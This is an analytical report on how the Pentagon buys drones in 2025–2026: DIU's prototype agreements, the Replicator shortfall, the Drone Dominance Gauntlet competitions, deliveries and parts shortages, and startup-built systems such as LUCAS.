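| Solicitation | Companies send in their short proposals | About 10 days |
| Selection | The best companies pitch in person, write a full proposal and negotiate an agreement | 60–90 days |
| Prototype | The company adapts its product and the customer tries it | 12–24 months |
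| Production | The customer may buy the product in quantity | None set |

Because nobody has set the specifications, DIU can pay for several approaches at once. A project to link military and commercial satellite networks drew 132 proposals, and DIU signed nine agreements.

DIU usually misses its target for the selection stage. GAO found that 85 percent of awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 took longer than 90 days, and the average was about 172 days. In fiscal 2023 the average was 197 days, according to Edwards (2024). DIU officials told GAO that 60 to 90 days was still an ideal, but not one they could reach soon. At the average pace, a company that finishes its prototype in a year can expect a production contract about 18 months after it applies, if the customer has the money ready.

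### Other transaction agreements

DIU's prototype deals are other transaction agreements (OTAs). A standard defense contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules on matters such as accounting and intellectual property. A company that has sold only to the public may have to set up a separate accounting system to comply. With an OTA, the two sides negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper", according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

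The Pentagon can use an OTA for a prototype if the deal meets at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Industry pays a specified share of the cost.
- A senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

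"Nontraditional" companies are those that have not recently held contracts subject to the government's full cost accounting rules, including Microsoft and the drug maker AstraZeneca. A large prime contractor can also meet the first condition by bringing in one such company.

Spending through OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, but much of the money went to established firms. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon directly received $8.2 billion of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed to OTAs from 2021 through 2024. They may have received more through consortia, membership groups that pass government money to companies and universities. Growth in OTA spending is therefore a poor measure of how much business start-ups are winning.

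The biggest time saving comes after the prototype. If the company won its prototype deal in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without another competition. That contract can be a second OTA or a standard contract. In 2024, the department committed about $16 billion to prototype OTAs and $2 billion to production OTAs. It does not track the standard contracts that follow prototypes, so the difference between these figures does not show how many prototypes failed.

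### What DIU's success rate measures

DIU keeps better records of its own projects. By the end of fiscal 2023 it had signed 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them, or 14 percent, had led to production contracts. DIU reports a success rate of 51 percent because it counts projects instead of agreements and leaves out projects in which no company has finished a prototype. If four companies build rival prototypes and one wins a production contract, DIU counts the project as a success.

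Both figures are legitimate, but 51 percent overstates the chances of any one company, and 14 percent understates them because many of the prototypes were unfinished. The rate had risen to 56 percent by the end of fiscal 2024, according to *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, testimony that Doug Beck, then DIU's director, gave to a House subcommittee in May 2025.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* counts a prototype as transitioned when it leads to a production or service contract with any federal agency. There is no minimum quantity, so an order for a few dozen units counts as much as one for thousands. DIU put the combined value of these contracts at $5.5 billion, which is the most the agencies could order, not what they spent.

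The Army's purchase of small reconnaissance drones for infantry companies shows how fast the route can be. DIU contributed $15 million in fiscal 2024, and Beck testified that the first units had their drones six months after the idea. A Navy purchase of small underwater drones took much longer. Two companies finished prototypes in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023.

Money explains much of the difference. GAO found that more than 90 percent of the funds for DIU's prototypes came from the military customers, who also have to pay for production, so a working prototype can still fail to reach production. To help, Congress gave DIU its first money for fielding, $589 million, in fiscal 2024.

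GAO also found that DIU had set no measurable goals for its newest mission, to meet the military's most urgent needs on a large scale. DIU promised to include targets in its fiscal 2026 assessment, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Owen West, who became director in 2026, reduced DIU's seven technology portfolios to three, covering drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs," networks that link many sensors to many weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*). DIU's earlier record includes satellites, energy and cybersecurity, so it may not predict how well DIU will do with drones.

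### Replicator's promise

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with weapons that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). DIU led the work.

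Hicks said Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two fiscal years. The department asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other purposes, obtained $200 million in the fiscal 2024 budget and requested $500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). If "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, the average would be about $330,000 per system, including software. Replicator was buying systems much more expensive than Ukraine's FPV drones, partly because a war in the Pacific would require longer ranges.

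The Pentagon kept most of the list secret but confirmed four aircraft: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X; and Performance Drone Works' C-100, a small quadcopter. The department also chose uncrewed boats and hired seven software companies, some of them to make different drones work together.

In May 2025, Beck told Congress thousands of systems would reach troops that summer. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, gave a lower figure after he left. He said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that "thousands more" were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025).

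The exact number is classified, but the shortfall is well supported. The Congressional Research Service's figure of "only hundreds" is rough. It comes from one former official, probably Allen, and later articles repeat it. He left before the August deadline, so his count leaves out the final deliveries. But other current and former officials suggested a similar number to DefenseScoop, and the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Replicator had missed its goal, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

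Allen nevertheless called the result "mission accomplished" (Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). That is defensible if the goal was to order thousands of drones, but Hicks had promised to field them.

### Why Replicator fell short

Some of the equipment was not ready. According to Kostenko, the Journal reported that drones failed to launch in tests in California, the steering failed on uncrewed boats, and software misidentified objects. Industry sources told The Washington Times (2025) that DIU had favored newer companies, some of which had only prototypes to sell. Many programs in the middle tier of acquisition (MTA) had the same weakness.

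The budget calendar probably hurt Replicator too. Half the planned money was in the request for fiscal 2025, which began less than eleven months before the deadline and was funded entirely by a continuing resolution. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned a House subcommittee in October 2023 that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited cases and outside the normal budget rules.

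The other explanations come from people with reputations to protect. One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration saw Replicator as a Biden-era project and gave it "an extremely low priority." Another said the services cut their purchases during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate. An industry source said that some of the services disliked DIU, which needed their cooperation for Replicator. Politics may well have slowed orders in 2025 but cannot explain the boats' steering failures.

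In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), then part of Special Operations Command. Some people involved feared that the other services would lose access to the program, while others said DIU had always planned to hand it over. The counter-drone phase, Replicator 2, went to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

### Whether Replicator cleared a path

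Replicator's defenders say its more important purpose was to teach the department to buy quickly and repeatedly. Beck testified that nearly 100 prime contractors and major subcontractors had taken part and that about 75 percent of the companies were nontraditional. DIU took five months to get from an idea for the drone-coordination software to signed contracts. It began work on buying small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and had made three awards by that summer. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his acquisition reforms in November 2025, Beck welcomed them as taking the same changes "to the next level."

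Later programs took over Replicator's work more than they copied its process. DAWG took over its drones, and Task Force 401 took over its counter-drone plans. The Drone Dominance Program instead publishes prices and quantities in advance and buys the drones that do best in trials with troops. The Replicator process was also slow the second time. The Pentagon announced Replicator 2 in September 2024 and made the program's first purchase more than 15 months later, in January 2026.

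The case for Replicator is stronger for its effect on suppliers. Companies that received orders in 2024 had a reason to hire people and set up production lines before the much larger purchases of 2026. But nobody has published how many of them won those later orders.

### What the 2025 reforms changed

Hegseth's first major change was to end JCIDS, the joint requirements process. This should save less time than the old average of 852 days, because that figure includes the time a service spends writing and approving its own documents. Three new forums replaced JCIDS. One controls a pool of money for buying "promising solutions" quickly, The Washington Times reported. If the pool is large enough, it could shorten the wait for a budget line.

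The Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 put portfolio acquisition executives in charge of groups of related programs and gave them more freedom to trade performance for speed after a program starts. If a new radio is delaying a vehicle, for example, the executive can field the vehicle with an older radio and add the new one later. The executives can also move money between programs more easily, but only within the limits Congress sets.

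Congress supported much of this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act wrote the portfolio executives into law, which makes it harder for a future secretary to abolish them. It also raised the contract value above which companies must normally give the government certified cost data, from $2.5 million to $10 million. Another provision created a working group on the small-drone industry. The deputy secretary chairs it, and its report was due to the defense committees by April 1, 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee).

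The department has not published results on speed for any of these changes. It has not reported how long requirements take without JCIDS, how much the new pool has spent, or whether programs under portfolio executives deliver sooner. The largest programs have schedules that run for a decade, so it is too early to expect much from them, but the department could already measure how long it takes to approve a requirement or sign a contract. GAO has reason to want those figures because it found in 2024 and 2025 that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim.

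### Who is in charge of drones

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth created the office of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems and gave it most of the department's drone programs. The office covers aircraft in Groups 1 to 3, uncrewed boats, ground robots, defenses against drones, and the software that guides them (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*).

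| Body | Job | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Development, buying, fielding and support of most drones | Led by West, who reports to Hegseth |
| DAWG | Larger one-way attack drones and small boats | Part of the portfolio manager's office |
| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | Defense against enemy drones | Part of the portfolio manager's office |
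| DIU | Link between the drone portfolio and commercial companies | Separate; acting director Travis Metz reports to Hegseth |
| Military services | Training and using drones; buying the most expensive ones, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Keep control of major defense acquisition programs |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | A planned four-star command for drone and robotic warfare | Not yet established |

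The portfolio manager's office decides whether its programs move from one stage of development to the next, and it can stop any system from reaching the field. It can also order the services, through the Pentagon's comptroller, to shift money between programs. Only Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, outrank it on buying drones. Other parts of the department must clear their drone plans with the office before they talk to lawmakers.

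The office has less control over money. It inherited the April request for about $54 billion, which Congress had not approved by early December. Large transfers of existing funds still need the defense committees' consent. For now, the office mainly directs money that Congress gave to other organizations or approved in the 2025 reconciliation law, which set aside $2.5 billion for small drones.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. He said it would have "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale," meaning that the people who fight with drones would also help buy and change them. The target date is October 1, 2027, and the department needs new legislation first (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt, led by West and a Navy SEAL, Senior Chief Max Strasiser,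 is to try out the buying model. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, has a separate and much smaller Autonomous Warfare Command that works with DAWG (Task & Purpose).

Putting one office in charge should help companies that were unsure which part of the Pentagon could buy their drones, but only if the arrangement lasts. Under the June memo, the portfolio manager was to report to Feinberg, but by October West reported directly to Hegseth. Responsibility for Replicator's drones has already passed from DIU to DAWG and then to the new office, and the planned command may change it again in 2027. West and Metz had also worked together on the Drone Dominance Program, so some of the coordination between DIU and the new office may depend on the two of them.

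The office has made some deliveries. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had spent about $782 million that year on equipment for Central Command, which was fighting Iran. The equipment included more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

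About 94 percent of the items were counter-drone systems, and the announcement does not break that category down. The count also covers the whole year, but the office has existed only since the end of June, so DAWG and Task Force 401 must have started many of the orders. Even so, the Pentagon is fielding drones faster than it did under Replicator. Central Command received more than 1,300 attack drones in about ten months, while Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems of all types in two years. Wartime urgency and the 2025 reconciliation money may account for more of the improvement than the reorganization does.

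### What speed does to competition, prices and testing

Critics of faster buying worry that it removes checks that protect troops and taxpayers. Its effect on competition depends on the stage. DIU's short proposals make it easier for companies to compete, and the 27 problems it published in fiscal 2024 drew 2,436 proposals, about 90 each. But after the prototype, the law lets the department skip further competition, even if the production order is far larger than the prototype deal. The Army ordered its troubled IVAS headsets from Microsoft this way.

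The department does not have to use this shortcut. It can hold a new competition for cheap drones every few months, because many companies make similar products and a losing bidder can return with a better one. Repeating the competition is much harder for a large drone that only one company has spent years developing.

The government also often learns less about a company's costs under an OTA, so it has more trouble telling whether it is paying too much. Partly for this reason, officials planned to switch ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO studied to standard contracts for production. Price competition can protect the government without cost data, and such competition is realistic for small quadcopters. When there is only one supplier, cost data may be the government's main source of bargaining power. The higher threshold in the 2026 act therefore carries little risk for drones with many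 makers and more for specialized parts that only one firm supplies.

Testing is the most serious concern, because the department has cut the staff who independently oversee it. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office approves test plans for important programs, analyzes the results, and reports to Congress on whether the tests were realistic and the weapon worked, though it does not run most tests itself. With about half the staff, it can examine fewer programs or examine each one less closely.

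The cuts matter less for the cheapest drones because the office concentrates on large programs. Troops now judge small attack drones in the Pentagon's competitions, and their scores can show problems that would not be visible in a contractor's own demonstration. But the organization that runs those competitions also has a public goal of buying hundreds of thousands of drones, so it has more reason than a separate tester to overlook a bad result.

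That separation matters most for more expensive systems. Replicator's boats and attack drones cost enough that a bad order would waste a lot of money, and their failures in California came after the Pentagon had chosen systems and placed orders. Testing before the large orders would have delayed them, but the companies could have used the time to fix the steering and launch problems. The new portfolio manager can also impose that delay by keeping a system from the field, but would be stopping their own program and would have to explain the missed delivery to Hegseth.

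## The Drone Dominance Program: competitions, orders and deliveries

The Pentagon's main effort to buy small attack drones in bulk grew out of a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on July 10, 2025. Seven months later, troops were flying the first competitors' drones. Deliveries have been slower, probably because American companies cannot find enough parts made outside China.

### The July 2025 memo

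Hegseth told the department to treat drones under 55 pounds as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. According to SOFX, a special operations news site, the change exempts them from the complex interoperability rules that apply to aircraft and vehicles. He also rescinded two earlier policy documents, including guidance on applying the legal ban on Chinese drone parts. The ban itself stayed in force because only Congress can change it.

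The memo also moved authority to buy and operate drones "from the bureaucracy" to the troops, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo seeks to bolster U.S. military drone dominance*. But the department centralized the largest purchase that followed. Owen West told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that it did so to push prices down.

Hegseth also promised cheap, expendable drones to every squad, a group of about nine soldiers. He set the deadline at "the end of 2026" and gave priority to units in the Indo-Pacific, according to the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported the target as every Army squad by the end of fiscal 2026, on September 30, 2026.

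The Pentagon very probably missed the September date. It has not announced that every squad has drones, and five weeks before that date the program had delivered only 13,440, some of which inspectors had not yet accepted. The first deliveries were to go to about 17 units, which planned to use up most of the drones in training, so a squad could receive drones and soon have none left. Separate Army and Marine Corps purchases have equipped some units, but the Pentagon has not said how many squads they cover. If the deadline is instead December 31, the Pentagon still has a little time, though the program was already well behind on its first order.

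### Four rounds and $1.1 billion

The Drone Dominance Program consists of four competitions, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. After each one, the Pentagon orders drones from the companies with the best scores, with larger orders for higher ranks. Travis Metz, the program's manager, told senators that posting quantities and prices in advance removes the valley of death, the gap between developing a prototype and winning a production contract. A company that loses one round can improve its drone and enter the next.

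Officials have given several totals for the whole program. The December 2025 total comes from a U.S. Army announcement reported by Oliverio. The others come from West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, from Senator Roger Wicker at the March hearing, and from the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

| Date | Who gave the total | Drones | Deadline | Average price if $1.1 billion pays for all of them |
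|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Army announcement | About 340,000 | Two years | $3,200 |
| February 2026 | West and Metz | More than 200,000 | January 2028 | Less than $5,500 |
| March 2026 | Wicker | 300,000 | 2027 | $3,700 |
| June 2026 | Department of War | More than 200,000 | 2027 | Less than $5,500 |

The lower totals are probably minimums. In June the department still planned to raise its orders from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in a later one. Adding the 60,000 in the second phase brings the total to 240,000, which excludes one phase.

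The money will stretch that far only if prices fall a great deal. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026) gives the price caps for the second phase: $5,500 for a long-range drone and $4,500 for a smaller one meant for fighting at close quarters. If the missing phase is for 100,000 drones, the budget works out as follows:

- First phase, as planned: 30,000 × $5,000 = $150 million
- Second phase, at the caps: 30,500 × $5,500 + 25,500 × $4,500 = about $283 million
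- Left for the last two phases: about $667 million
- Average price for those 250,000 drones: about $2,670

In March, Metz aimed to get the price per drone below $2,000 by the end of the program. By June, the department's target was about $3,000. The second-phase price caps were also higher than the program had first projected, averaging slightly more than the $5,000 it had planned to pay in the first phase.

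Officials said in September that the second round's drones were cheaper than the first round's, and companies may well have bid below the caps. The only large orders with a public value do not show a clear drop in price. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros, a California start-up, had won orders worth roughly $100 million by October. If that sum covers all of the roughly 18,400 drones the program had ordered from Neros, the average is about $5,400 each. The sum may also include controllers and other ground equipment, so the drones could be cheaper than that.

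Lower prices may be possible. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 Neros drones, or roughly $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That price may exclude the warhead, a sizable share of the cost of a complete weapon. Metz put Ukrainian prices at between $500 and the low thousands and did not expect American companies to match Chinese prices. Even $5,000 is far below the $30,000 or $40,000 that the Pentagon used to pay.

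### The first two Gauntlets

The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, over two weeks in February and March 2026. About 100 people from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations flew the drones, and some of them had helped design the missions. Each drone's score combined its performance in the missions with the operators' opinion of whether they would take it to war. The program also assessed whether each company could build drones in quantity, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

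| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Results announced | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Entrants | 25 invited companies | 23 drone models from 19 companies |
| Training for operators | Two hours per model | Four days (planned) |
| Range results | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 long-distance models reached 15 km |
| Companies on the leaderboard | 11 | 9 |
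| Drones the Pentagon planned to buy | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

Skycutter, a small British company with front-line experience in Ukraine and a factory in Atlanta, won the competition. It scored 99.3 and Neros, in second place, scored 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Skycutter's drone can trail up to 20 kilometers of optical fiber, a considerable advantage in Georgia, where Metz described the forest as very difficult for radio. Other entrants used software that locked onto the target for the last 100 meters.

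The Pentagon published the 24 percent figure only in September, when it wanted to show how much the drones had improved. It did not say whether the figure counts flights or models. Six of 25 models would be exactly 24 percent. If the figure does count models, at least five of the 11 winning companies received orders for drones that had not reached 10 kilometers. The program ranked companies against one another and had up to 12 places to fill, so it could buy a drone that had failed the hardest mission. Buying imperfect drones makes some sense for training and for getting factories started, but less if troops may soon have to fight with them.

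For Gauntlet 2, the Pentagon held a qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in June. It drew 49 companies, whose own pilots flew 79 systems. The finalists then brought 120 drones each. The rules called for unscripted missions by day and night against moving and stationary targets. Long-range drones were to strike up to 20 kilometers away under continuous electronic warfare. The smaller drones had to work inside buildings, trenches and bunkers up to 2 kilometers away.

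Operators flew 1,858 sorties, or about 81 for each model (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, came first in the long-range contest. Neros used the same aircraft to place first at close quarters and third at long range. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, together more than a third of the planned purchase.

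The range results show progress, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. The qualifier had already removed most of the weaker designs, and operators were due to get four days to learn each system instead of two hours. The 15-kilometer result also doesn't show how often each model got that far. With about 81 flights per model, the Pentagon should be able to calculate hit rates, but the officials who announced the results in September gave only rankings.

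The program was due to begin Gauntlet 2.5, a contest for "bomber" drones, in October. The Pentagon had announced no results by early December. Gauntlet 3 should begin in spring 2027, and the competition is due to end that fall.

### Orders and deliveries

The first order was smaller than Metz had told the Senate. By early June the program's online tracker showed orders for 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Metz was still speaking of 30,000 that month. In August the tracker showed 22,320. The third-placed company, Napatree, still had no deal in early June, and Perennial later took its place.

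The program's goal was to receive half of each order within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that by August 25, more than five months after the competition, companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 percent of those ordered. Three of the 11 companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones. Most of the others had delivered about half of their orders, while the tracker showed no deliveries from Perennial. Neros had earned a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

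A delivered drone is not always ready for use. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as "pending inspection." Roblin notes that inspectors may have found problems with parts, or the delay may have been bureaucratic. Inspections had slowed Neros too. By early June it had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, but the military had accepted only 1,040.

Deliveries sped up over the summer. The tracker showed 2,960 drones shipped by early June, so the rate since then can be compared with the average.

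- Mid-March to August 25: 13,440 ÷ 5.5 months = about 2,400 a month
- Early June to August 25: 10,480 ÷ 2.7 months = about 3,900 a month
- Ukraine in 2026, by Metz's estimate: about 500,000 a month

Even at the summer rate, Ukraine was building nearly 130 times as many drones, and in about 19 hours it could build as many as the American program had received in total. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two industries because it compares a whole country's wartime output with deliveries to one program. Neros alone was making about 2,500 drones a month earlier in the year, some of them for other buyers. But even a generous estimate of those other sales would not bring the two countries close.

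To deliver the second order of 60,000 drones within six months, companies will have to average 10,000 a month, more than two and a half times the summer rate of 3,900. At the summer rate, they would finish around the end of 2027, after the last Gauntlet.

Press reports since August 25 have covered new orders but not how many of these drones have arrived. In November, Seapower Magazine reported deliveries to Central Command, but they were of other kinds of equipment. In October, Hegseth said that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year." This program cannot deliver that many by the end of December, because its first two rounds of orders total fewer than 90,000 drones. He may have meant fiscal 2027, or orders planned for later rounds.

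### Parts from outside China

Roblin thinks the delays are most likely due to a shortage of parts that comply with American law. Section 848 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying drones that use certain parts from China. The ban covers flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera), ground control systems and operating software. Its purpose is to prevent spying, sabotage and dependence on a possible enemy for supplies.

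Motors and batteries are not on that list, but Metz told senators that the program would go beyond the law and ban Chinese ones from the second phase on. Roblin includes both among the scarce parts, along with sensors, computer chips, navigation systems and the electronics that control motor speed. The law cannot fully explain a shortage of motors and batteries in the first phase. Some companies may have switched to non-Chinese ones early so that the same design could enter Gauntlet 2, or sensors and chips may have caused most of the delay.

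These parts are scarce because China won most of the civilian market years ago. Wicker said that Chinese companies, helped by tens of billions of dollars in subsidies, had taken more than 90 percent of the world market for small nonmilitary drones. Their high production volume made their parts cheap, and American parts makers had few customers left. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said in March that only one American company, ePropelled in New Hampshire, made drone propulsion motors. When Senator Ted Budd asked whether it could make them in large numbers, Metz answered, "No, but they will." Company heads had also told Budd that they couldn't find enough infrared cameras outside China.

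To check where parts come from, inspectors have to go through a drone's list of materials, look into who owns the company, and take the aircraft apart. The Pentagon has moved its list of approved drones from DIU to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which has more staff for this work. West admitted that many smaller components inside American weapons still come from China. He aims for the program's drones to be American or allied by late 2027.

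Program officials expected the shortage. They hoped that large, predictable orders would reveal which parts were scarce and give companies a reason to make them, and West said two Pentagon lending offices were ready to help once the problems appeared. This is a reasonable way to find an industry's weak points, but it means the first deliveries will be late. A motor maker that starts expanding when the order arrives is unlikely to have a new production line running four and a half months later.

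The orders are more clearly expanding drone assembly than the supply of parts. Deliveries rose over the summer, and about twice as many companies entered the second qualifier as had flown in the first Gauntlet. Neros planned a new factory in Torrance, California, to produce 100,000 drones by the end of 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. It already buys all its electronics in the United States and plans to make its own motors, which now come from allied countries. The factory and motors are still plans, however, and Neros may not be typical because it is the program's most successful supplier. Eight of the 11 first-round winners were behind schedule in August, which suggests that most companies had not solved the parts problem.

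Orders are also less steady for each company than for the industry as a whole. Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones were two of the three companies that finished their first orders by August, but neither made the Gauntlet 2 leaderboard, so they had set up production and then won nothing from the next round. If better drones beat them, the competition worked as it should, but a parts supplier that built its plans around either company now has to find another customer. The program plans to cut the number of winners to between three and five by the last round, which would make orders larger and more predictable for the remaining companies. Wicker said that demand would have to continue for "quite a few years," but the program's money is due to run out in 2027 or soon after.

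### What a Gauntlet leaves out

A Gauntlet shows whether operators can fly a drone to a target after a short introduction, which makes it a better basis for buying than a written proposal. A similar test would have helped with the Army's IVAS headsets. In the first round, the two-hour limit on the introduction exposed drones that only their makers' pilots could fly well. But the operators were experienced drone pilots, so the round did not show how well the average infantry soldier would fly the drones.

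Electronic warfare was the main omission from Gauntlet 1. The program left GPS denial and communications jamming for the second phase, according to DroneXL (2026), although the forest caused radio problems of its own. The program therefore placed its first order, for 22,320 drones, without testing the models against the countermeasure that stops most drones in Ukraine. For Gauntlet 2 it invited the counter-drone Task Force 401 to try to knock down every drone. The published results do not show how many drones the task force stopped or how strong the jamming was, so nobody outside the program can tell how the winners would do against Russian or Chinese jammers.

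A jammer can also change between rounds. Metz said the drones' software needs to change much faster than every six months, and that companies often retrain the software's models nightly or weekly. He had watched companies modify their systems during the trial at Fort Benning. That speed is useful only if the new software reaches drones the military already owns. A Gauntlet scores the version flown that week but does not test whether a unit overseas can update several hundred drones a few months later.

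The program also chose drones and warheads partly through separate contests. In Gauntlet 1, 17 of the 26 companies that Inside Unmanned Systems counted brought a drone with its own munition, including nine of the 11 winners. The program then held another contest for cheap warheads that would fit many drones, and chose five companies. Penetration tests of those warheads were due to continue through August. The delivery count covers drones, so troops may have fewer complete weapons than it suggests.

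Storage received little attention because the Pentagon plans to store few of these drones. Senator Mazie Hirono asked where 300,000 of them would go and whether they would become obsolete. Metz answered that troops would use most of them in training within months. That would teach soldiers to fly drones and avoid a stockpile of outdated ones. But he also estimated that proper training would use up hundreds of thousands of drones a year, while the program may buy little more than 200,000 over two years. Unless the services fly cheaper practice drones or rely more on simulators, the program will leave very few for a war.

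Any reserve of drones would need tests that a two-week competition cannot provide. Batteries lose capacity in storage, and heat, damp and rough transport can damage connectors and cameras. Even a drone designed to destroy itself may need to withstand repeated use, because units may fly it many times in practice before they arm it. Acceptance inspections can find a forbidden part or a faulty motor on arrival, but they cannot identify a battery that will fail months later. The program could test for these problems by taking random drones from each delivery, storing some for six months, and having troops fly them alongside new ones.

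Hegseth's memo gives priority to units in the Indo-Pacific, some of which may have the least use for these drones. Metz told Hirono that the distances there make first-person-view drones unsuitable for many missions. They could still be valuable to Marines defending an island or clearing a town. The 10-kilometer mission in Georgia and the 15-kilometer one in Colorado did not test flights between islands.

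## Startup-built boats, aircraft and long-range attack drones

First-person-view drones can't cross the distances of the Pacific, so the Pentagon also buys uncrewed boats, jets and attack drones with ranges of hundreds of miles. Newer companies make many of these. Supporters of these companies argue that they deliver faster than traditional prime contractors. They have built working machines quickly, but there is much less evidence on how many they can build and how well the machines perform in combat.

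| | LUCAS | FQ-44 | FQ-42 | Corsair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Long-range attack drone | Uncrewed jet | Uncrewed jet | Uncrewed boat |
| Maker | SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company | Anduril, founded in 2017 | General Atomics, an established firm | Saronic, founded in 2022 |
| Start | Grew out of a target drone; date unclear | Prototype contract, April 2024 | Prototype contract, April 2024 | Unveiled October 2024 |
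| First test | Ship launch December 2025; earlier tests unclear | First flight October 2025 | First flight August 2025 | Unclear |
| First production order | Unclear | June 2026 | June 2026 | Disclosed in late 2025 |
| Delivered | An unknown share of about 1,300 attack drones | First factory-built aircraft finished July 2026 | In production by July 2026 | An unknown share of just over 100 vessels |
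| Unit price | About $35,000 | Under $30 million | Under $30 million | No reliable figure |
| Use so far | Strikes on Iran from February 2026 | Tests | Tests | Strike on an Iranian naval base, July 2026 |

### LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed

The Pentagon wanted a training drone so that air-defense crews could practice shooting down attack drones, and it gave SpektreWorks a captured Iranian Shahed to work from, according to Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy*. The company built a target drone called the FLM 136. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, concluded that the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) was most likely an armed version of the FLM 136. In March 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said American forces had captured the Iranian drone, "pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" and were now firing the result at Iran (The Washington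 Times (2026)).

The copy looks like a Shahed but is smaller. The FLM 136 is 3 meters long and weighs up to 81.5 kilograms at takeoff, including a payload of up to 18 kilograms, according to Army Technology. The Shahed-136 is estimated to weigh around 200 kilograms and carry a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. LUCAS has a reported range of 500 miles, about enough to fly from Okinawa to Taiwan.

LUCAS reached troops very quickly once the Pentagon had shown it in public.

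- July 16, 2025: SpektreWorks' drone appears in a display in the Pentagon courtyard.
- November 23: LUCAS drones are on the tarmac at a base in the Middle East.
- December 3: Central Command announces Task Force Scorpion Strike and its LUCAS squadron.
- December 16: The USS Santa Barbara launches one in the Persian Gulf, the first launch of an aerial attack drone from a Navy warship.
- February 28, 2026: American forces fire LUCAS drones at Iran on the first day of the war.

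The whole sequence took less than eight months. Army Recognition's *US develops LUCAS kamikaze drone to surpass Iranian Shahed-136* reports that the drones in the courtyard had gone from concept to readiness in as little as 18 months. That figure is for the fastest of them and may not include the earlier work on the target drone. SpektreWorks also avoided much of the usual trial and error by starting with a finished design that Iran and Russia had already tested in war.

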